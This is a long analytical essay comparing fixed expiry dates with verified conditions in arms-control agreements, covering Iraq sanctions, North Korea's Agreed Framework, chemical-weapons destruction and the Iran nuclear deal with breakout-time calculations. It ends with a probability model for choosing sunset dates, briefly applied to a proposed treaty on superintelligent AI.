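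The American statements about Saddam probably weakened his incentive to comply, but they do not explain all his behaviour. He had hidden weapons from the start, and Iraq had kept up the deception for years before Albright and Clinton spoke. By 1998, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he no longer expected the Council to lift the sanctions, because it had kept them in place after he believed he had fulfilled its resolutions. By then he was also weakening the embargo through a programme, begun in late 1996, that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. Iraq collected about $11 billion outside the approved channels between the early 1990s and 2003.

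According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq chose not to resume making chemical munitions because it wanted the sanctions lifted. The embargo probably helped keep Iraq disarmed, even though the Council never certified that it was.

The weapons restrictions lasted even longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* noted that Saddam-era resolutions still barred the country from developing these weapons, even though it had a new and relatively democratic government. The Council lifted those restrictions in December 2010, more than seven years after the invasion.

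### Reactors for inspections in North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 made each side's later steps conditional on the other's. North Korea froze its plutonium-producing reactors and related plants almost immediately, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Fuel from these reactors is harder to divert to weapons. The United States also promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was to build the reactors and supply the oil.

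The remaining steps formed a chain:

1. KEDO completes "a significant portion" of the reactor project.
2. North Korea complies fully with its inspection agreement, so that the IAEA can work out how much plutonium it made in the past.
3. KEDO begins delivering key nuclear parts for the first reactor, and North Korea begins sending away spent fuel that contains enough plutonium for a handful of weapons.
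4. KEDO finishes the first reactor, and North Korea begins dismantling its old nuclear facilities.
5. KEDO finishes the second reactor, and North Korea finishes dismantling.

The project fell behind at once. North Korea spent months resisting South Korean reactors (Wit 1999, *The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization*). KEDO and North Korea signed a supply agreement in December 1995, nine months late according to Aoki (2017, *KEDO*). The United States had trouble raising money for the oil, which often arrived late.

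South Korea and Japan had promised to finance most of the reactor project, but the loans were not in place until early 2000, according to *Obstacles to the KEDO LWR Project* (Jun, 2001). Work also slowed after a North Korean submarine landed infiltrators in the South in 1996 and after North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. North Korea then demanded several times the agreed wage of $110 a month for its labourers and withdrew about half of them. KEDO eventually hired workers from Uzbekistan instead.

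KEDO poured the first concrete for a North Korean nuclear reactor in August 2002. By then it did not expect to finish the reactor before 2008 (Kerr, 2002, *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor*). The IAEA needed three to four years for its inspections, so the United States wanted them to start immediately. North Korea reportedly said it would not allow inspections for at least three years, and complained that the United States was far from meeting its 2003 target.

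Both sides could defend their positions from the text. North Korea did not have to comply fully until KEDO had built a significant portion of the project, and KEDO had barely started. But if inspections began only then, construction would have to stop until the results came in. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *KEDO to be delayed*, KEDO had shown North Korea a schedule in which, without inspections in 2002, heavy equipment would arrive after 2005 and the 2008 completion date would be at risk.

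By a rough calculation, a delay in inspections would have held up every later step. Suppose North Korea had admitted inspectors in August 2005 and the IAEA had taken three to four years to finish its inspections. The key parts and the removal of spent fuel would have had to wait until 2008 or 2009. Wit expected construction to need another three to four years after that, so KEDO would have finished the first reactor between 2011 and 2013. North Korea would not have had to start dismantling its old facilities until then, about a decade after the original target date.

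North Korea also had a reason to delay the inspections. Jun reports the view that uncertainty about its nuclear past was its best leverage over the United States, and a thorough inspection would have ended much of that uncertainty. Many members of Congress disliked the agreement and were in no hurry to fund it. Each government could delay its own step and blame the other.

Inspections might not have settled the matter even if the inspectors and the host had both been willing. South Africa let the IAEA go "anywhere, anytime" after giving up its nuclear weapons, and the agency's work there still took about two years. Wit notes that some questions remained afterwards about how much uranium South Africa had enriched.

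The agreement had no backstop date. The closest thing to a default was President Clinton's promise in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (Clinton, 1994). If the reactor project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would use the full powers of his office to provide the reactors from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which monitors at the plutonium sites could not detect and which offered a second route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO ended the reactor project on 31 May 2006, citing North Korea's continued failure to take the required steps, and North Korea tested a nuclear device that October.

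The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The freeze worked because it began immediately, without waiting for reactor construction. Removing the plutonium and dismantling the plants would have been more permanent, but the parties scheduled those steps last and never reached them.

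### Chemical weapons, tonne by tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its parties ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. The parties could extend a member's deadline by up to five years, to 29 April 2012. Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stocks, both missed the extended deadline.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | About 40,000 tonnes | Nearly 28,000 tonnes |
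| Share destroyed by April 2012 | About 62 percent | About 90 percent |
| Amount remaining | About 15,000 tonnes | About 2,800 tonnes |
| Completion | September 2017 | July 2023 |
| Time past the final deadline | 5 years 5 months | 11 years 2 months |

Russia's main problem was money. It inherited the Soviet stockpile during an economic collapse, depended partly on foreign aid to build its destruction plants, and did not open the first one until December 2002. Russia missed the Convention's April 2000 deadline for parties to destroy just 1 percent of their most dangerous weapons.

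The American delay had more to do with local opposition and technology. The army planned to burn the weapons, but people living near some depots feared toxic smoke. In 1996 Congress told the army to study other methods and delayed the incinerators planned for Colorado and Kentucky. The army eventually chose to neutralise the agents chemically at both sites, but the new plants did not begin destroying weapons until 2016 and 2019. The army could not move the weapons to a working incinerator in another state because federal law prohibited transporting them across state lines.

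The Convention did not allow a second extension. In December 2011 its parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, that any country that missed the April 2012 deadline must finish destroying its chemical weapons in the shortest time possible, set a planned completion date and report regularly on its progress. The decision put diplomatic pressure on Russia and the United States without declaring them in violation or releasing them from the duty to destroy their weapons. If that duty had lapsed at the deadline, the two countries would have had no obligation to destroy the roughly 18,000 tonnes they had left.

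This milestone worked much better than the other two. Inspectors could count weapons as their owners destroyed them, which is far easier than proving that none exist. Both governments also wanted to get rid of their ageing stocks, and neither had to wait for the other to finish.

But the OPCW could verify only the destruction of what the parties declared. In September 2017, it confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. The Novichok attack in Salisbury came less than six months later. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The condition was easy to verify partly because it left out the risk from undeclared weapons.

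### What a date would have left out

A fixed end date would have avoided these disputes, but only because nobody would have had to decide whether the risk had gone. If the Security Council had limited the ban on Iraqi exports to five years, the ban would have ended in April 1996, weeks before UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam. The Council would have lost much of its leverage less than a year after learning how thoroughly Iraq had deceived it. A longer term might have worked better, but in 1991 the Council had no good way to choose one, and it expected to collect the weapons in about 90 days.

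Still, the experience with Iraq made several governments wary of sanctions with no end date. In May 2000, the Council imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. The two countries signed a peace agreement that December, and the embargo lapsed the following May. Time limits became common in later UN sanctions. With a time limit, a permanent member can end an embargo by vetoing its renewal, rather than prolong it by vetoing its removal.

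## The Iran nuclear deal and its staggered dates

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined dates with verified conditions. Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. Some restrictions were set to last from five to 25 years, and others had no end date.

Most of them concerned enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs about 90. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. In 2015 most of its centrifuges were IR-1s, an old and inefficient model, but its engineers were testing better ones, including the IR-6 and IR-8.

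The negotiators intended the limits to end. Under the deal's text, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), Iran's programme would grow "at a reasonable pace" into a commercial one while the other governments gained confidence that it was peaceful. Iran would then have the same status as any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dates were in effect a forecast of how long it would take to build that confidence.

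### The timetable

The negotiators finished the deal on 14 July 2015, and it took effect on 18 October (Adoption Day). On 16 January 2016 (Implementation Day), the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the first cuts to its nuclear programme, and most nuclear sanctions ended. In the table, the UN measures are counted from Adoption Day and the limits on Iran's programme from Implementation Day.

| Length | What ends or loosens | Planned date |
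|---|---|---|
| 5 years | UN restrictions on arms sales to and from Iran | October 2020 |
| 8 years | UN restrictions on missile technology | October 2023 |
| 8 years | Ban on making IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges; Iran may make up to 200 of each a year, at first without rotors | January 2024 |
| 8.5 years | Ban on testing IR-6s and IR-8s in groups of up to 30 | July 2024 |
| 10 years | The UN resolution itself, including the power to restore sanctions | October 2025 |
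| 10 years | Cap of 5,060 working centrifuges, all IR-1s | January 2026 |
| 15 years | Enrichment cap of 3.67 percent; stockpile cap of 300 kg; bans on enrichment at the underground Fordow plant and on extracting plutonium; daily access for inspectors at the Natanz plant | January 2031 |
| 20 years | Surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows | January 2036 |
| 25 years | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |
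| No end date | Promise never to seek nuclear weapons; early notice of new nuclear facilities; removal of spent fuel from the Arak reactor | None |

The deal's longest-lasting provisions cover the start of the supply chain. To enrich uranium at a secret plant, Iran would need ore and centrifuges that inspectors had not counted. By tracking both, inspectors could make such a plant hard to supply, even after the limits on the known plants had ended.

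The deal also called for foreign ministers to meet every two years to review progress. They could adopt decisions only by consensus, so they could not lengthen a restriction unless Iran agreed.

### Transition Day

*Annex V*, the implementation plan published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), set Transition Day at eight years after Adoption Day or when the IAEA reported its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, "whichever is earlier". On that day the EU would end most of its remaining nuclear sanctions. The American government would ask Congress to repeal sanctions that presidents had only waived, and the Iranian government would ask parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access.

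The IAEA draws a broader conclusion about a country only if it applies both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. Inspectors must find no sign that the country has diverted declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The second finding covers the whole country, so it takes longer. Japan, a cooperative country with a large nuclear industry, waited more than four years for the broader conclusion. The IAEA reviews the conclusion every year and can withhold it if new doubts arise.

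Iran was a much harder case. In December 2015, the IAEA assessed that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009. Inspectors would have had to satisfy themselves that nothing remained of the effort.

The words "whichever is earlier" meant that the finding could bring Transition Day forward but not delay it. "Whichever is later" would have given Iran a strong incentive to satisfy the inspectors, but Iran would also have risked Iraq's experience, in which sanctions continued because nobody could certify that the conditions for ending them had been met.

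An IAEA finding that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful would not have changed the enrichment limits. The 3.67 percent cap would have lasted 15 years even if the IAEA had made that finding in the fifth year, and it would have ended on schedule even if inspectors still had serious questions.

By Transition Day, 18 October 2023, the IAEA had not concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so the agency no longer had the access it needed to reach that conclusion. The UN missile restrictions still ended that day. The EU and Britain kept their own sanctions, saying Iran had been breaking the deal since 2019.

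### From three months to a year and back

The enrichment limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time. The Obama administration estimated the pre-deal breakout time at two to three months and wanted at least a year, so that other governments could detect a breakout and respond.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. Turning F kilograms of uranium with a uranium-235 share of f into P kilograms of product with share p and W kilograms of waste with share w takes:

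SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, which is the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much from natural uranium takes somewhat under 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Producing it from uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent takes only about 1,450 SWU, because the early stages of enrichment require the most work.

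The next table is a rough calculation from the deal's limits, not an official estimate. It is based on an output of 0.8 SWU a year for an IR-1 and 6 SWU a year for an IR-6. After year 10 it includes only IR-6s, made at the maximum rate the deal allowed.

| Stage | Centrifuges | SWU a year | Uranium on hand | SWU needed for one bomb | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 10,000 IR-1 | 8,000 | Several tonnes at about 3.67% | 1,450 | 2 months |
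| Years 1–10 | 5,060 IR-1 | 4,050 | 300 kg at 3.67% | 3,950 | 12 months |
| End of year 13 | 1,000 IR-6 | 6,000 | 300 kg at 3.67% | 3,950 | 8 months |
| After year 15 | 1,400 IR-6 | 8,400 | Several tonnes at 3.67% | 1,450 | 2 months |
| After year 15, with more enrichment | 1,400 IR-6 | 8,400 | About 150 kg at 20% | 290 | Under 2 weeks |

(The 300 kg is a weight of uranium gas and contains only about 200 kg of uranium. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and then to build the bomb.)

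The stockpile cap mattered about as much as the centrifuge cap. With 300 kg, Iran had less than a third of the uranium-235 it needed for a bomb and would have had to enrich the rest from natural uranium. In this calculation, breakout time therefore falls most steeply after year 15, when Iran could store any amount of uranium and enrich it above 3.67 percent.

Better centrifuges could have made breakout time fall sooner. If each IR-8 had achieved 15 SWU a year, a thousand of them alongside the IR-6s would have cut breakout time at the end of year 13 to just over two months. In 2016 the Associated Press obtained part of Iran's confidential enrichment plan, under which Iran would replace its IR-1s with up to 3,500 advanced centrifuges in years 11 to 13. The news agency estimated that this would cut breakout time to six months or less.

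### Years 13 to 15

Barack Obama acknowledged the problem in an interview with National Public Radio in April 2015, while negotiators were still working on the final text. He said a more relevant fear was that by year 13, 14 or 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges, and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero". A State Department spokeswoman later said he had been describing what might happen without a deal, but the years he gave match the deal's timetable. In the same answer he defended the deal, saying that for more than a decade a breakout would take at least a year, and that by the end of that period the United States would know far more about Iran's programme.

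Critics objected that the limits would expire regardless of what Iran did. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that Iran could keep to the deal, wait for the limits to expire, and then legally build a large enrichment industry that would leave it only weeks from a bomb. He wanted the restrictions to stay until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbours, its support for terrorism and its threats to destroy Israel. This would have replaced the dates with conditions, but no inspector could certify that a government had given up aggression, and Iran would hardly have accepted Israel or the United States as the judge.

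Defenders of the deal answered that Iran was already two to three months from having enough material for a bomb. If the deal worked, the United States would be no worse off in year 15 than in 2015, and it would have gained a decade or more. Obama also argued that a later president would have every option Obama had, including force. Iran's promise not to build nuclear weapons would not expire, nor would ordinary IAEA inspections.

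They also pointed out that some of the monitoring would outlast the limits. This was true for ore and centrifuge parts, but less so for the enrichment plants. The right to daily access at Natanz would have ended after 15 years, together with the caps on enrichment and stockpiles. So would the procedure for settling disputes over suspicious sites, which required Iran to let inspectors resolve their concerns within 24 days. Inspectors would have lost some of their strongest rights just as breakout time fell to weeks.

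The deal's defenders had the better argument about a secret plant, while its critics had the better argument about a large legal one. If a breakout takes a year and inspectors notice it after a month, other governments have 11 months to respond. If it takes two weeks, they have almost no time, even if inspectors notice within days. More monitoring couldn't fully make up for such a short breakout time. Still, neither Netanyahu nor anyone else had shown how to get Iran to accept the 2015 limits permanently.

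### The limits fail early

Donald Trump made the dates one of his main complaints about the deal. In January 2018 he told European governments that he would leave unless they helped him obtain limits with "no expiration date". Iran would not reopen the deal, and the Europeans and the United States could not agree on a supplement. On 8 May Trump withdrew, calling the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable", and restored American sanctions. Until then, the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

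Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the deal's limits. It passed the stockpile and enrichment caps in July 2019, dropped the centrifuge limit in January 2020, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by April 2021. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran now needed about 12 days to produce enough material for a bomb, compared with about a year in 2018. The deal was then in its eighth year, and under the original timetable Iran should still have needed about a year.

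Critics had feared that the limits would lapse prematurely, after year 10. They lapsed several years earlier than that, after an American president had left the deal partly to prevent such a lapse. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept to the limits until 2031 if the United States had stayed, but it did keep to them for more than three years, including the first year after the American withdrawal.

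Some UN restrictions still ended on schedule, including the arms restrictions, which expired in October 2020. The United States had asked the Security Council that August to extend them, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members abstained.

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes set back Iran's programme and stopped its enrichment to near weapons-grade levels, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), but key materials and technologies survived. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the attacks. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and from then on nobody outside Iran could estimate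 its breakout time with much confidence.

### Snapback

The 2015 deal's strongest enforcement tool, a procedure called *snapback*, also had an end date. Any other party to the deal could notify the Security Council that it believed Iran was in "significant non-performance". The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could normally veto new sanctions, but here it could veto only the continuation of relief, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

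Snapback was to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025, but the enrichment and stockpile caps were to last until January 2031. For more than five years, the caps would still have bound Iran, but the other parties would have been unable to restore UN sanctions if Russia or China objected.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that it had left the deal and was no longer a party, and most governments ignored its announcement that the sanctions had returned. In the summer of 2025, Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, offered to put off the October deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. They were not satisfied with the response, and on 28 August they notified the Council to start snapback.

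On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour and nine against, so the resolution failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision for six months failed a week later by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time at the end of 27 September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired.

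Iran, Russia and China rejected this. On 18 October they declared that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule, and the UN restrictions with it. They relied on paragraph 8, under which the resolution's provisions would end ten years after Adoption Day and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

Britain, France and Germany could point to paragraph 9, which cancels the ten-year expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. Paragraph 12 also terminates the measures in paragraph 8. The dispute is therefore about whether their August notification was valid. Iran, Russia and China argued that it was not, because the three governments had neither kept their own promises on trade nor properly completed the deal's dispute procedure.

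The European reading seems stronger. Paragraph 11 requires only that a party "believes" there is significant non-performance, and Iran had plainly exceeded the limits. But the deal's text also calls for a description of good-faith efforts to use the dispute procedure, so the objection has some basis. No court has ruled on the dispute. In practice, the sanctions apply in countries that accept the European reading but have much less force in Russia and China, which matter a great deal to Iran's trade.

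### Twenty years or five?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, six weeks after the 2015 deal's cap on centrifuges would have expired. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. At talks in Islamabad that weekend, the United States proposed that Iran stop enriching uranium for at least 20 years, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say*. Iran offered a "single digit" number of years, which other reports put at up to five. Trump then objected to his own negotiators' 20-year figure.

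The two sides also disagreed about the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The United States wanted Iran to send it abroad, but Iran offered to dilute it under monitoring (down-blending). Axios reported that an Iranian member of parliament on the negotiating team blamed these two American demands for the lack of a deal.

In June, the Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) described a possible compromise in which Iran would halt enrichment for 15 to 20 years and dismantle its nuclear facilities. But the memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June set no length for a halt. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that the memorandum left enrichment to a final deal, to be negotiated within 60 days unless both sides agreed to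 extend the talks. Iran repeated its promise never to obtain nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed that it would, at a minimum, down-blend its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision.

Another 60-day limit soon led to a dispute. Since the start of the war, Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. In the memorandum, Iran promised to arrange safe passage for commercial ships "with no charge for 60 days only". Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Iran took this to mean that it had a recognised right to manage the strait and was only suspending fees for two months. The United States and the Gulf states rejected that reading. A temporary ban on fees can imply that fees are legitimate afterwards, much as critics of the 2015 deal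 thought its temporary caps made a large enrichment programme legitimate once the caps expired.

Fighting resumed within two weeks of the signing, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. On 7 July the United States revoked a licence that let Iran sell oil, which Iran called a breach of the memorandum. Trump declared the ceasefire agreement "over". *Islamabad MoU* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, acknowledges that the 60 days ran out in mid-August without a final deal.

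### The autumn talks

By autumn Iran and the United States were arguing mainly about what had to happen before nuclear talks. Iran demanded an end to the American blockade of its ports, sanctions relief, the release of its frozen money and an end to the fighting across the region. According to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026), the Trump administration wanted nuclear concessions at the start, instead of leaving them to a second stage as in June.

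The Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026) describes, citing regional officials, a two-day plan that Qatar suggested to bridge the gap. On the first day, the United States would lift the blockade and release some of the money, and Iran would let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites. On the second day, Iran would reopen the strait under a temporary arrangement. Long talks about the enriched uranium and the rest of the programme would follow.

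This plan tied each step to an action by another side, with very little time between the two. That would have avoided the long chain of steps that stalled North Korea's reactors, but it would also have postponed the hardest nuclear questions until the United States had given up some of its leverage.

On 10 November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed an Al Arabiya report that mediators had proposed capping Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent, the same level as in 2015. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, did not say how long the cap would last. The next day, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran refused to send its stockpile abroad.

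The talks had stalled over that stockpile by 21 November, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). On 29 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there were no new developments worth mentioning, though a two-day plan was still under consideration (Webindia123, *No new developments in talks with US*, 2026). The two governments had not agreed on capping or halting enrichment, or on an end date for either.

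### Where the numbers came from

The limits in the 2015 deal had a technical basis. Capping Iran at 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gave a breakout time of about a year, and uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, the maximum allowed, is suitable for power-reactor fuel. The one-year target was a judgement about how long governments would need to detect a breakout and agree on a response.

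The lengths came mainly from bargaining. In March 2015 Obama told Reuters that he wanted Iran to freeze its programme for "double-digit years", and Iran's foreign minister called the demand unacceptable. Ten years was the shortest term that met the demand, and some of the other dates followed from it. For example, the 8.5-year date for larger centrifuge tests is defined as a year and a half before the end of year 10, which would have given Iran time to try out the new machines before installing them. That is a sensible engineering schedule, but it is not evidence that Iran would be less dangerous by then.

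The public case for specific time periods was even weaker in 2026. The officials and other sources who described the American and Iranian offers to Axios gave no technical reason for 20 years or for a single-digit term. There was little reason for the 60-day negotiating period except urgency. Negotiators had needed nearly 20 months after the interim agreement of November 2013 to reach the 2015 deal, and they missed several deadlines.

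A long halt has one technical advantage over the 2015 timetable. If Iran dismantled its centrifuges and made no new ones, it would have to rebuild its industry after the halt ended, so breakout time would remain long for a while. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could start making and testing better centrifuges before the main limits expired. More of Iran's trained engineers would also retire during a 20-year halt than during a five-year one, though they could teach their successors.

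The effect depends heavily on the stockpile. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium at 60 percent contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. By the same formula as before, enriching enough of it to weapons grade for one bomb would take only about 60 SWU. A hidden plant with 170 IR-6s could do that in roughly three weeks, so Iran would need very little equipment to break a halt of any length.

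Down-blending Iran's whole stock to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would raise the work needed for one bomb from about 60 SWU to 1,450. But it would leave Iran with nearly nine tonnes of uranium, more than 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed, so Iran would also have to export most of it or dilute it further to restore the old safety margin.

The Arms Control Association proposes to judge any new deal by whether it significantly lengthens the time Iran would need to build a bomb and whether inspectors could detect a violation early enough for others to respond. By that test, what happens to Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium matters more than whether a halt to enrichment lasts five years or 20. The uranium would still be usable after either period, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

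## Why a calendar date can miss the technological risk

Engineers can calculate Iran's breakout time from its centrifuges and its uranium. Nobody can calculate the danger of a technology that is still changing in this way, so negotiators who set an expiry date for limits on it have to guess how long the danger will last. A simple probability calculation shows how far off that guess can be, and how much it would help to tie expiry to a verified condition instead.

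Let X be the year, counted from the start of the agreement, in which the risk becomes manageable. Let T be the year in which the restriction expires. The negotiators choose T without knowing X. If T comes first, the restriction lapses X − T years too early. If X comes first, it lasts T − X years too long. The averages over all possible values of X are:

Expected premature lapse = mean of max(X − T, 0)

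Expected surplus restriction = mean of max(T − X, 0)

(The "max" counts a negative gap as zero.)

### An illustrative case

Suppose the negotiators think X is equally likely to fall before or after year 10, but could fall much later. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of X follows a bell curve, has this shape. With a median of 10 years and a spread, or sigma, of 0.8, the risk has a 10 percent chance of becoming manageable within about four years and a 10 percent chance of taking about 28 years or more. These figures are invented and describe no particular technology.

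| Expiry date | Chance of expiring too early | Expected premature lapse | Expected surplus restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 81% | 9.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 years | 50% | 5.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 20 years | 19% | 2.7 years | 8.9 years |

A time limit set at the median of ten years misses by almost 12 years on average when it is too early, compared with about four when it is too late. This is because a technology can't become safe sooner than now but can stay dangerous for a very long time.

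### The best single date

The choice between 10 and 20 years depends on how much harm is done by letting the restrictions lapse too early and by keeping them too long. Let g be the harm from each year without restrictions while the risk is still unmanageable, and r the harm from each year of restrictions after it has become manageable. Let F(T) be the probability that the risk has become manageable by year T.

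Now suppose the negotiators consider moving the date back by one year. If the risk is already manageable, which has probability F(T), the extra year costs r for nothing. If it isn't, the extra year saves g. The extension is worth making as long as g × (1 − F(T)) is larger than r × F(T). The best date is where the two are equal:

F(T) = g / (g + r)

A shopkeeper can use the same arithmetic to decide how many newspapers to stock when unsold copies are worthless. Discounting future costs does not change the answer, because it shrinks both sides of the comparison equally.

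If lapsing too early and lapsing too late are equally harmful, the best date is the median, ten years. If a premature lapse does nine times as much harm, the negotiators should choose a date they are 90 percent sure is not premature, which is about 28 years away. That is longer than any dated limit in the Iran deal. If it does 99 times as much harm, the best date is about 64 years away, with an average of 51 years of surplus restriction. A short term can also be best. If the restriction delays something valuable, such as new medicines, and a surplus year does four times as much harm as a premature one, the best date is about five years away.

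The best date depends heavily on the spread. With the same median and g nine times r, a sigma of 0.4 gives a best date of 17 years and a sigma of 1.2 gives 47. Two governments that agree on the median and the costs could therefore want dates 30 years apart if they disagree about the spread.

They may have no good way to settle the disagreement. Nelson (2018) argues in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that arms-control negotiators seldom have the probabilities that such a calculation needs. Intelligence agencies can supply estimates, but too much information is missing for anyone to be very confident in them. The formula is therefore more useful for testing a proposed date than for choosing one. If a government proposes ten years, and thinks that letting the restriction lapse too early is nine times as bad as keeping it too long, it should check whether it is 90 percent sure that the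 risk will be manageable by then.

### When no date is late enough

Some risks may never become manageable. Let p be the probability of that, and let F describe X in the cases where the risk does become manageable. The chance that it is manageable by year T is then (1 − p) × F(T), and the best date satisfies:

(1 − p) × F(T) = g / (g + r)

The left side cannot exceed 1 − p, however late the date. If p is at least r / (g + r), extending the restriction by another year is always worthwhile, so no finite date is best. This threshold is 10 percent when g is nine times r and 1 percent when g is 99 times r. Just below the threshold, the best date is very late. When g is nine times r, it is about 37 years away if p is 5 percent and 62 years away if p is 9 percent.

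This is one way to defend the "unlimited duration" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far more capable than people. Someone who thinks a premature lapse would be catastrophic would reject any end date if they had even a small doubt that the danger will ever pass. But the result compares only dates, and a restriction without a date can still end when a condition is met.

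### Adding a condition

Suppose a certifying body could recognise immediately and without error that the risk had become manageable. A restriction that ended when the body certified this would never end too early or too late. Adding a date could only make the timing worse, and the wording would determine which of the two errors it introduced.

A restriction that lasts until "the later of 10 years and certification" never ends too early, which protects people exposed to the risk. It lasts too long if the risk becomes manageable before year 10, and the expected surplus is 2.1 years. Under "the earlier of 20 years and certification", the restriction never lasts too long, which protects the parties it binds, but it lapses prematurely if the risk outlasts year 20. The expected premature lapse is 2.7 years. The Iran deal used "whichever is earlier" for Transition Day.

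Real certifiers make mistakes. Suppose a panel reviews the technology every three years and each time has a 5 percent chance of passing it while it is still dangerous. If the risk really becomes manageable in year 12, the panel has three chances to make this mistake, in years 3, 6 and 9. The chance of a wrongful release is:

1 − 0.95³ = 14 percent

More frequent reviews would make matters worse. Annual reviews would give 11 chances for a mistake and raise the probability to 43 percent. Requiring two passes in a row at the three-yearly reviews would cut it to about 0.5 percent, but the second correct pass would not come until year 15. The two-pass requirement works only if the mistakes are independent, because a panel that misses a danger its tests cannot detect will probably miss it again three years later.

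The table compares these rules across the example's full range of X, with g set at nine times r. In the last column, each year of premature lapse counts as 9 and each year of surplus restriction counts as 1.

| Rule | Chance of ending too early | Expected premature lapse | Expected surplus restriction | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single date, 28 years | 10% | 1.6 years | 15.7 years | 30 |
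| Later of 10 years and perfect certification | 0% | 0 | 2.1 years | 2 |
| Earlier of 20 years and perfect certification | 19% | 2.7 years | 0 | 24 |
| Three-yearly reviews with 5% false passes | 17% | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 21 |

The imperfect panel ends the restriction too early more often than the 28-year date does, but its average loss is lower because it avoids most of the surplus. If the rate of false passes rises above about 8 percent, the governments would do better with the date.

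A minimum term protects against early mistakes only if the drafters word it carefully. Under a plain "later of" rule, a false certificate issued in year 3 would release the technology in year 10. If the agreement instead required a certificate issued after year 10, the first review that could count in the earlier example would be in year 12, when the panel would be right.

### How late should a backstop be?

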